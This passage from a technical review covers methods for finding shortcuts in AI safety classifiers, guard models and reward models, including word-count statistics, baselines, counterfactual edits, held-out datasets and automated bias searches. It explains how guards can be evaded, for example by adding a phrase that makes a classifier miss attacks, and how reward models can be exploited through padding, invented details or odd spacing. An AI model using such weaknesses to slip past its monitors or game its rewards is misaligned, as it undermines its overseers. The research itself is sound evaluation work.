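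Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a simple statistical test. For a word that occurs in *n* examples, let *p* be the share of those examples with a given label, and *p*₀ the share expected if the word had nothing to do with the label. Then

z = (*p* - *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 - *p*₀) / *n*)

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Suppose half the examples in a dataset are labelled harmful, and a word occurs in 400 examples, 260 of them labelled harmful. The harmful share for that word is 260 / 400 = 0.65, a typical chance deviation is √(0.25 / 400) = 0.025, and z = (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.025 = 6. For any one word, chance alone would produce a value this high about once in a billion tries.

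A dataset contains many words, so some will look unusual by chance. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions. To keep the risk of even one false alarm at 1%, they divided that 1% by 28,000 (the *Bonferroni correction*), so a word needs a z of about 5 to be flagged.

z depends on the number of examples as well as the share. If the word in the example had occurred only 40 times, with the same share of 0.65, z would be 1.9, which is unremarkable among thousands of words. But a very common word that occurs in 40,000 examples gets a z of 6 if just 51.5% of them are harmful. The test therefore picks up slight associations that a ranking by share alone would miss. In SNLI, for example, the words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

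Even these slight associations seem to affect models. The researchers gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time as its whole input. On average, the 50 words most associated with entailment made the model 14.7 percentage points more confident in that label than the 50 least associated words did. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For entailment in RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, it was 2.2 points. However, inputs are normally longer than one word, and a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

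Collecting more data from the same source does not remove the bias. Suppose the people who write the examples discard a fraction *r* of the harmless ones that contain a certain word, perhaps because the word sounds wrong in a harmless request. Harmful examples then make up 1/(2 - *r*) of the remaining examples with that word, so a share of 0.65 corresponds to an *r* of 0.46. Collecting four times as much data leaves the share at 0.65 and raises z from 6 to 12.

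The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. If a language model wrote the 400 examples from 40 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 40 independent examples would, and a z of 6 would be badly overstated. Safety datasets contain a lot of model-written text, so it makes sense to count each template once.

The same test works for length, formatting, the source of an example or the type of response. Feng, Zang and colleagues did a count of this kind in their audit of WildGuardMix and found only harmless labels on refusals.

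### When the word is legitimate evidence

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that in tasks meant to test whether a machine understands language, no single word should reveal the label, so any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They accept that "amazing" usually signals a positive film review, and that using it makes sense if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. A safety classifier also has a practical goal, so its developers have less reason to object to every informative word.

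Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that correlation alone does not make a feature spurious. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise, but reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "film" leaves the opinion unchanged, while replacing "amazing" can reverse it.

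Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the correct label without being correlated with it. If reviewers use "wasn't" equally often in praise and in criticism, its z will be about zero, yet adding it to a sentence can reverse the meaning. He concludes that identifying which correlations are a problem requires knowledge of the task.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) ask two questions about a feature: would the correct label change if something else replaced it, and would adding it to other examples produce the label? For a film director's name, both answers are no, so a model should ignore the name. Replacing a negation often changes the correct label, but adding one to other examples usually doesn't produce that label, so a model needs to use both the negation and the rest of the sentence.

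Many alarming words, like negations, matter only in some contexts. Replacing "kill" in a threat may make the text harmless, but adding "kill" to a question about a frozen computer program does not make the question dangerous. Deleting or balancing every word with a high z would therefore go too far. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too little balancing leaves spurious correlations, while too much removes useful information. It is better to treat a high z as a reason to test the model.

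### Predicting the label from part of the input

A *partial-input baseline* is a model that sees only a part of each example that should not be enough to determine the label. The classifier that labelled SNLI sentences without seeing the captions was one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
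2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the shortened examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples.

A full response is often recognizably harmful without the prompt, so a response-only model's success is weak evidence of a shortcut. It is stronger evidence if a model can predict the label from only the first five words of a response, or from only its length and formatting.

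High accuracy proves that the labels are predictable in a way the designers didn't intend, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a model trained on the full input may not predict them that way.

Low accuracy proves even less, because some shortcuts only work when a model sees both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber demonstrated this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Every code word appeared with all three labels, but each pair of code words appeared with only one. A model could therefore use the pair to get every answer right without understanding either sentence, but it could learn nothing from one code word alone.

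A milder case appears in the real SNLI data. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, although one noun would be of little use to a person. With the noun, the model solved 15% of the examples that the first model had got wrong.

Another useful baseline is a classifier that uses the whole input but is too simple to capture its meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied detectors that use a language model's internal activity to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. The detectors were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on. But naive Bayes, the method behind early spam filters, was 84% to 100% accurate using only counts of words and short phrases. A near-perfect score on such easy datasets is therefore not evidence that a detector recognises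 harm.

Careful human review cannot replace these baselines. For *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026), a reviewer checked all 3,000 examples in a new safety test set. Simple baselines using single words, templates and similar examples still detected regularities left by how the set was made.

### Changing an input to see whether the verdict changes

Testers have to change a trained model's inputs to find out what it relies on. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes *sensitivity tests*, where a small change should reverse the model's prediction, from *invariance tests*, where the change should not affect the prediction.

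*Contrast sets* test how sensitive a model is to small changes in its input. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents them for ten datasets. Experts made them by slightly editing existing test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. In a safety test, a question about getting into one's own locked car could be changed to ask about a neighbour's car. A model that relies on the words the two questions share will give both the same label and get one wrong.

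The experts wrote the edits without watching how any model responded, so that the edits would not reflect that model's quirks. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every version right. A model with an 85% chance of getting each version right would be consistent on only 52% of sets of four, if its mistakes were independent. Models performed up to 25% worse on these sets than on the original tests. For many of the datasets, producing roughly 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work.

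If a model gets an edited example wrong, its decision boundary is wrong near that example. The error doesn't always reveal the cause, because an edit that changes the correct answer may also introduce something unfamiliar to the model. Passing the tests is much weaker evidence that the boundary is right, since nobody can write every possible variation.

Joshi and colleagues found a case of this in HANS, which tests whether models assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made of its words. They compared HANS with MultiNLI sentence pairs that also had high word overlap. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the assumption gives the wrong answer.

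| Model | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 56.2% | 93.6% |

Some of the failures on HANS may reflect unfamiliar grammar, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passive sentences. The MultiNLI pairs may be too easy, because about half of the exceptions to the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in the training data contained a negation that hints at the correct label. Both tests show that the shortcut exists, but they differ on how much damage it does.

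*Counterfactual pairs* avoid some of this ambiguity by changing only the suspected cue. They are easiest to make when testers can insert the cue mechanically, as with the refusal sentences in the earlier experiment on guard models. Even then, a verdict might change because of some other effect of the edit, or because the model's verdicts vary from one run to the next.

*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tests guards that check an AI agent's actions before they happen. It submits the original and edited inputs repeatedly to measure random variation, and includes a placebo edit that changes only the formatting. If a guard changes 9% of its verdicts after the real edit, 5% after the placebo, and 4% when it receives the same input again, only about 4 percentage points of the 9 are due to the cue, because the placebo accounts for the other 5.

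Measuring accuracy along with changes in the verdict also helps. "Auditing Failure Attribution" tests judges that look for the error that made an AI agent fail. Testers move one cue within the record of the agent's work and leave the error where it was. Some judges may then place the error where the cue now is. Others may depend on the cue without doing so, and only a drop in accuracy would reveal that.

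### When a rewrite changes too much

Making a text more polite or complex is harder than inserting a sentence, because it requires rewriting the text, which may change other things as well.

Wang, Wei and colleagues had this difficulty when they tested whether their detectors recognised harm. They used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The detectors recognised only 8% to 37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rewrote some of them with different sentence structures, the detectors recognised 83% to 100% of the rewritten requests as harmless.

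The researchers concluded that the detectors had learned the sentence patterns of harmful requests. But they had told GPT-4o to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and their sample replacement for "launder money" was "lauder clothes", so some of the requests must have been strange. The second rewrite could have removed that strangeness along with the pattern. Making similar replacements in ordinary requests would show whether the detectors flag any strange wording.

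The detectors also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. This is better evidence of a shortcut because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's rewriting. It suggests that the detectors rely on alarming words rather than sentence patterns.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a feature, such as a positive tone, changes a reward model's score. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without the feature is misleading if the two groups differ in other ways, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each response to change only the feature. But GPT-4o also fixed typos without being asked, so they developed a way to correct for imperfect rewriting.

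Their solution is to rewrite the response twice and ignore the original. The table shows one film review from a test of whether starting a text with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it shouldn't.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | -7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | None | -5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | None | -5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero, because GPT-4o had cleaned up both of them. In general,

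effect of the feature = average of [score of the rewrite with the feature - score of the rewrite without it]

As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel, the false effect measured with the simpler methods grew, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

The correction works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. These assumptions can fail if, for example, the rewriter adds facts when lengthening an answer but deletes them when shortening it.

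Reber and colleagues then tested several leading reward models. Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers gave a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did, so much of the apparent preference for long answers may come from their content. The correlations between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues reported also do not separate length from content. Their experiment with a length-only reward avoids this problem, but it measured what a policy can gain from length, not what a reward model responds to.

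The method is cheap enough for routine use. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Holding out whole datasets

All of these tests start with a cue that someone already suspects, but *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need one. Max Fomin, of the security company Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, attempts to bypass safety training, prompt injections, emails and ordinary questions. He trained simple classifiers to detect the malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity.

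Developers usually test such a classifier with *cross-validation*. They divide the examples at random into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. In *leave-one-dataset-out* testing, developers instead train on all the datasets but one and test on that one. Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 datasets to hold out in turn.

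He measured performance with the *AUC*, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.845 |
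| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Testing on the official test sets for six of the datasets gave an AUC of 0.997, so they were no better than cross-validation at revealing the problem.

Individual results varied widely around the averages. The Llama classifier flagged under 1% of harmless emails from the energy company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, but 17% when it didn't. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the classifier based on the smallest Qwen model caught none. When HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was left out of the training data, the Llama classifier caught only 43% of those requests.

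One reason for the gap is that many of the datasets contain only one label. Six of the held-out datasets had only malicious prompts and five had only harmless ones, so any feature that identified one of these datasets also revealed its label. A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But there was also an accuracy gap of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels, so one-sided datasets don't fully explain the gap.

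### Which features depend on one dataset?

To look inside the classifiers, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on few inputs and often interpretable. A classifier trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin calculated how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing from the training data:

retention of feature *j* = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w_j* without dataset *i* / *w_j* with all datasets

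Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the datasets. The weight stays above 1.8 when most of them are missing, but falls to 0.06 without one particular dataset. The feature's retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03, so nearly all of its apparent value comes from that dataset. A negative retention means the feature switches from indicating harm to indicating harmlessness, or the reverse.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, in Llama 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts, and in Gemma 44% were. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and one of 0.7 gives 56%.

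Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as active on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple count would have made them look like good evidence of an attack. Retention can also make a useful feature look like a shortcut, because a feature that detects a real kind of attack will lose its weight if only one dataset contains that kind.

Low-retention features do not explain the performance gap. When Fomin removed all 14 of them from the Llama classifier, its average AUC fell by 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information. He therefore does not claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap.

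He also tried seven standard fixes, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and training the classifier against a second network that tries to identify the dataset. None came close to closing the gap, and their effects on overall performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7 points.

The largest loss came from removing the 16 directions in Llama's internal activity that best identified the dataset. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to detect attacks. This is unsurprising if a dataset contains a single kind of attack, because the features of that attack also identify the dataset.

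For the same reason, the gap may come from shortcuts, from the classifier never having seen anything like the attacks in the missing dataset, or from both. Fomin's test, which held out whole categories, suggests that the second cause is real. The classifier correctly classified 71% of plainly harmful requests when one of the two datasets of such requests was held out, but only 45% when both were.

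Training on more datasets seems to help classifiers catch harmful requests from datasets they haven't seen. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained their detectors on one harmful dataset at a time, and those based on the same Llama model caught 15% or 42% of the requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Fomin's classifier trained on many more datasets and caught 91% of AdvBench's requests, also without training on them. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is approximate.

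Harmless test data should also come from sources not used in training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector that caught 99.98% of attacks from families missing from its training data, with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so a detector could have done well by learning to recognize that pool and flagging everything else. Such a detector might raise many false alarms on harmless prompts from elsewhere.

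### What these tests miss

Counting finds only features that someone thought to count. A team that checks only words will miss patterns in punctuation or sentence structure, which is one reason to generate hypotheses automatically, as the next section describes. Testing features one at a time also misses combinations, such as the paired code words, and there are too many combinations to check them all. A vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million possible pairs.

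Leave-one-dataset-out testing can reveal the effect of a pattern nobody has thought of, but only if the pattern changes from one dataset to the next. If every dataset contains polite harmless prompts and blunt harmful ones, a classifier that relies on politeness will do well on all of them. The test also cannot predict performance on inputs unlike those in the datasets, such as a new kind of document or text in a new language.

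Testing a system on a dataset held out of training measures how well it handles *natural shift*, where the data changes for reasons unrelated to the system. *Adaptive testing* measures how well it handles someone who studies its responses and changes their inputs to defeat it.

Suppose a phrase makes a classifier miss half of the harmful prompts that contain it, but only one in 10,000 harmful prompts contains it naturally. In a test on naturally occurring prompts, the phrase raises the miss rate by 0.005 percentage points, too little to notice. An attacker who discovers the phrase can add it to every prompt and get half of them through. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap in his test may still be easy to attack, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve recent defences.

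*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also treats ordinary safety and resistance to attack as separate properties. It subtracts a system's safety score under attack from its score on the same kind of test without attacks. A small difference can result from a shortcut. Some developers train systems to recognise the style of known attacks and refuse anything that resembles them, even harmless requests. Such a system can score higher under attack than on the ordinary test. Testing it on harmless requests written in the same style would reveal the shortcut.

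A fixed collection of attacks, however varied, is not an adaptive test, because the attacks don't change in response to the system. For example, Lowd and Meek's more accurate spam filter was far easier to fool for people who could send it test messages.

### Where to start with limited time

A team that has the training data and only a few weeks could run the checks in this order:

1. **Count.** Compare the labels across sources, authors, formats and words. This takes minutes and can reveal problems that would distort every later test, such as a source with only one label.
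2. **Train simple baselines.** A word-count model and one or two partial-input models take perhaps an hour. They show how high a score is possible without understanding the text, which makes it easier to judge the real system's score.
3. **Test the strongest suspects with counterfactual pairs.** This requires only queries to the finished model, plus placebos and repeats, and it is the first step that can prove the model relies on a cue.
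4. **Hold out whole datasets.** Fomin's simple classifiers took minutes for each dataset. A large guard model needs a full training run each time, so the team may have to hold out only the two or three most distinctive sources.
5. **Write a contrast set.** Experts need about a week, and they can concentrate on the distinctions that the earlier steps found to be weak.
6. **Test adaptively.** Testers who start here may spend their time rediscovering cues that a word count would have found in minutes.

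A team that buys a guard model without its training data has to start with the counterfactual pairs. If the system will face attackers, the team should reserve time for adaptive testing at the outset, even if that means skipping the contrast set, because none of the other checks measures what a determined attacker can do.

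## Finding unknown shortcuts with automated search and interpretability

A counterfactual pair can only test a cue that someone already suspects. For example, nobody would have thought to check whether one of OpenAI's rewards favoured goblins until the word kept turning up in ChatGPT's answers. Holding out whole datasets doesn't require a suspected cue, but it only shows that a classifier depends on something in the data and doesn't identify what. Researchers have therefore begun to automate the search for possible cues. Most of this work concerns reward models, which make guesses easy to check because they can score any answer.

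### Breeding hypotheses

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose possible biases, test them and refine the most promising ones. They use the word *attribute* for any feature of a text that a short description can capture. For each attribute A, a language model rewrites answers to produce counterfactual pairs, and the researchers calculate two numbers:

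R(A) = average of [reward with A - reward without A]

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with A

The judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for human opinion. An attribute A counts as a bias if adding it raises the reward (R(A) > 0) but usually makes the answer worse in the judge's view (J(A) < 0.5).

The search runs separately on each topic, such as Python debugging or requests for political opinions:

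1. Six open chatbots answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model compares answers to the same prompt and lists features that go with high scores. After merging near-duplicates, the search starts with 64 attributes.
2. A rewriting model adds each attribute to a sample of answers and changes as little else as possible.
3. The search discards the attributes with the lowest R and those with the highest J, then keeps the 16 that best combine a high R with a low J.
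4. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to step 2.
5. After five rounds, the last ten attributes face new prompts and three rewriting models from different companies.

This adds up to 320 attributes per topic, 64 at the start and 64 in each of the four later rounds. In the first step, the researchers didn't tell the language model that they were looking for reward model biases, because it might then have listed the well-known ones. They also reversed the scores they showed it, so the task appeared to be describing what bad answers had in common. This steered the model towards undesirable features.

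Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, using 20 topics. After validation and a manual check, 17 candidates from seven topics remained. They included a stock closing line in coding answers, a claim to learn continuously from conversations, and a made-up quotation from an official. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 replicated for both the reward model and the judge.

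This last test required an effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models, so the researchers took the middle of the three p-values, doubled it, and multiplied it by 17 as a Bonferroni correction. The result had to be below 0.01. For example, a middle p-value of 0.0002 would become 0.0068 and pass, while one of 0.0004 would become 0.0136 and fail.

The strangest candidate was extra space between words, which appeared in answers about politics. It descended from an attribute that was not a bias at all:

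| Round | Attribute | Effect on reward (R) | Judge prefers it (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | -0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | -0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

A typo in one of the sampled answers led the search to a series of typographical attributes. The first two lowered the reward but survived because each round removes only some of the candidates. The final version, triple spacing, raised the reward less than its parent did, but the judge rejected it much more consistently. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so a method that only compared existing answers could not have proposed it. The reward model also favoured triple spacing on most other topics where users wanted ordinary conversational text.

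To test whether the rounds of variation improved the search, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 attributes per topic. The search with five rounds found the most and strongest biases, followed by the search with three rounds and then the one with a single large round. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they could run each search only once and only six topics produced any results.

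They also planted artificial preferences in a reward model, such as a preference for headings or lists, to find out what the first step misses. That step could often propose the right attribute even when random noise swamped the planted effect. It did worst when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the attribute. A shortcut triggered by something chatbots rarely write is therefore among the hardest to find, and the search finds it only if a variation happens to lead to it.

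### How far to trust the judge

The search defines a bias as a disagreement between two models, so it cannot find a shortcut they share. If the reward model and the judge both overrate long answers, J will be above 0.5 for length and the search will discard it. This is plausible because an earlier Claude model was among the judges that accepted near-empty answers.

The judge can also be wrong about what is undesirable. One of the 17 candidates was to suggest a mental health professional to someone distressed by their belief in a conspiracy theory, which many people would consider good advice. In two of the three published examples, the rewriting model had attached the suggestion to a bare refusal to help, so the judge's verdict may reflect the awkward reply more than the advice.

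Wang and colleagues expect the choice among capable judges to matter little, but they tested only one. Having a judge from another developer, or a few dozen people, evaluate the final candidates would cost far less than the search. For mathematics and code, a developer could check whether the answer is correct instead of using a judge.

Automated search may find a real shortcut but describe it too narrowly. On questions about made-up events, the search found that an invented quotation raised the reward. The researchers suspected a broader shortcut, so they wrote their own attribute for plausible but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. Training the reward model to ignore invented quotations would have left most of this problem in place.

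A policy may also never learn to exploit a bias that the search finds. If the original model almost never shows a trait, such as triple spacing, the trait can stay rare even after training multiplies its odds. Invented details are much more common in ordinary answers and earn a larger reward, so they are the more urgent problem.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI has tried to describe a whole reward model in one readable document. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, present a method called ARGO, which searches for a *rubric*, a written list of grading criteria. They give the rubric to a language model judge and measure how closely its preferences match the reward model's. The best rubric minimises

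average KL divergence between P(answer 1 preferred) from the reward model and P(answer 1 preferred) from the judge with the rubric

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer an 80% chance of being preferred. The divergence is zero if the judge also gives 80%, 0.19 if it gives 50%, and 0.83 if it gives 20%. The divergence therefore penalizes a confident mistake much more than indecision.

A language model writes candidate rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write ones that match the reward model better. Its instructions also change during training to include feedback on earlier attempts. For one reward model, the early rubrics were full of caps and overriding rules that the judge could easily misapply. Later rubrics dropped most of these and matched the reward model better on new comparisons.

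OpenAI applied ARGO to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for ordinary users put relevance and concrete results above accuracy, describing such results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured confident answers that accept the user's premise. The experts' rubric favoured direct answers and short refusals, and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email.

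These descriptions fit the 2025 sycophancy problem, a comparison Sodhi and colleagues also make. But the two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the rubrics may partly reflect what people were asked to compare. In a separate test on web pages, ARGO found that a reward model favored visual design over working features and had preferred a good-looking page with broken buttons.

For ordinary users, the best rubrics reached about 76% accuracy when ARGO learned from the reward model's preferences and about 64% when it learned from the users' original choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers think this is because a reward model smooths out the noise in individual choices. A rubric with 76% accuracy still gets about a quarter of comparisons wrong. It could easily miss a shortcut that affects one comparison in a thousand, because adding a line about that shortcut would barely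 improve its accuracy.

A good match also doesn't prove that the reward model uses the criteria in the rubric. If confident answers tend to be longer, a rubric that rewards confidence will agree with a reward model that rewards length. ARGO doesn't edit the answers to vary one without the other. It also writes a single rubric for each domain, which may be too coarse when preferences differ between, say, sales reports and legal documents. And OpenAI has not yet shown that deleting an unwanted line from a rubric and training against the edited version produces a better policy.

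### Explanations that survive edits in both directions

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, use edits to check explanations and then use the results to train the model that writes them. This explainer sees two answers to a prompt and is told which one the reward model scored higher. It describes possible reasons, such as "answers the question before giving context". A rewriting model then makes two edits:

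- It adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's reward.
- It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that answer's reward.

An explanation passes if both rewards move in the predicted direction. The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o. It then writes several explanations for each pair and is trained again, with direct preference optimization, to favour passing explanations over failing ones.

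The table shows the share of explanations that passed both edits, for an explainer with 4 billion parameters. "Fixed list" is an earlier method that chooses from attributes its designers wrote in advance.

| Reward model | Fixed list | GPT-4o | Explainer, first stage | Explainer, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 21% | 36% | 32% | 48% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 23% | 35% | 27% | 41% |
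| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 38% | 43% |

Learning from the edits helped with all three reward models, but most explanations still failed. The test is also lenient, because a tiny change in the right direction counts. If edits moved rewards up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass.

Passing doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right either. In one example, a low-scoring answer to "Why can cattle fly?" suggested that cattle have wings but cannot naturally fly. The rewriting model added an opening sentence saying plainly that they cannot fly, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The explanation was that the reward model gives direct answers higher scores, but the new sentence also made a muddled answer more accurate. Removing the direct opening from the better answer reduced the reward by 1.3 points, which is perhaps a fairer estimate of the effect of directness.

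He and colleagues also used the explanations to repair reward models. From 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral, they found six suspicious preferences, including those for padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, and uncertainty ranges that look precise. To make new training data, they had GPT-4o add such features to answers that people had rejected, and checked that the preferred answer was still better. Fine-tuning on these comparisons trains the reward model not to favor a worse answer because it has these features.

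As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. Each cell below gives the original model's score, then its score after the ordinary data, then its score after the targeted data.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench (general ability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
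| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 71% of the improvement. The targeted data had a clearer advantage on JudgeBiasBench, at least for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork V2, initially the best of the three, gained about a point on each test, but its score on the sycophancy part of RewardHackBench fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

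It is less clear whether RewardExplainer can find unknown shortcuts. Its training data included two datasets chosen to cover known ways of exploiting reward models, and padding and polished style are familiar problems. The triple spaces that Wang and colleagues found are better evidence that automated search can find new shortcuts.

### Searching the answers themselves

All of these methods rely on a language model to generate a description. Some other methods search directly for answers with surprising scores and leave the explanation for later.

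The simplest search method is to test every token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, which scores each token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer. The group later used it to compare the values of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models. A complete ranking is practical because Llama 3 has only about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000.

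When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, two reward models that Christian and colleagues examined closely gave words for minority groups some of the lowest scores of all, alongside terms for violence or fragments of broken code. The researchers suspect that the words for minority groups appeared mostly in unsafe or rejected training examples. If so, the models had learned to associate mentions of these groups with bad answers. An audit of length and formatting would have missed this association.

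The ranking alone doesn't show that people would disagree with it, so the study compared the reward models with EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. Out of more than 7,000 items, visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the ten reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and a two-word answer has no context, but the gap is too large for a few unusual visitors to explain.

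On a prompt about the best thing ever, all ten reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. This could be because positive words are more common in English. When the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the pattern remained in only two of the ten models on that prompt, but in eight of the ten on a prompt about the worst thing ever. They suggest that the pattern comes from the language models the reward models were built from, which learned to predict common words more often.

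Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token ones. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues adapted a search algorithm that other researchers had built to attack chatbots. It found high-scoring strings, many of them ungrammatical. Such strings may reflect one model's quirks more than how it treats normal answers.

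In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) keep the search closer to normal language. They look for good answers that a reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high. To find the first kind, a policy trained on human preferences writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, the method considers only the policy's most likely next tokens, which keeps the answer good, and picks one that lowers the reward while still reading naturally. To find the second kind, they use a policy trained on reversed preferences and pick tokens that raise the reward.

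Two simpler methods, random changes and rewrites based on listed attributes, found many bad answers with high scores but did poorly at finding good answers with low scores. Such good answers would be easy to overlook in practice, because a policy stops writing answers that score badly, so nobody sees them.

Pathmanathan and Huang then used the failures as extra training data. They applied the search to the 5% of comparisons that the reward model already found easiest, since earlier work suggested that these influence training most. This enlarged one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 comparisons. They tested the retrained models on answers with added padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. They reported that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although it fell slightly for capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from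 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or about three and nine more mistakes on test sets of 512 comparisons each.

The method produces examples of failures but does not identify what they have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang note that someone must still analyse the examples to find the reasons for the failures. The language models in Wang and colleagues' search are good at this, so a developer could combine the two methods by having those models describe the failures, though neither study tried it.

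### Looking inside models and preference data

Sparse autoencoders can suggest cues that nobody has described in advance. Movva and colleagues (2025) applied them to preference data, which lets developers look for features that correlate with the chosen answers before training a reward model. Like any analysis of the data alone, this only identifies possible shortcuts and doesn't show that a reward model would learn them.

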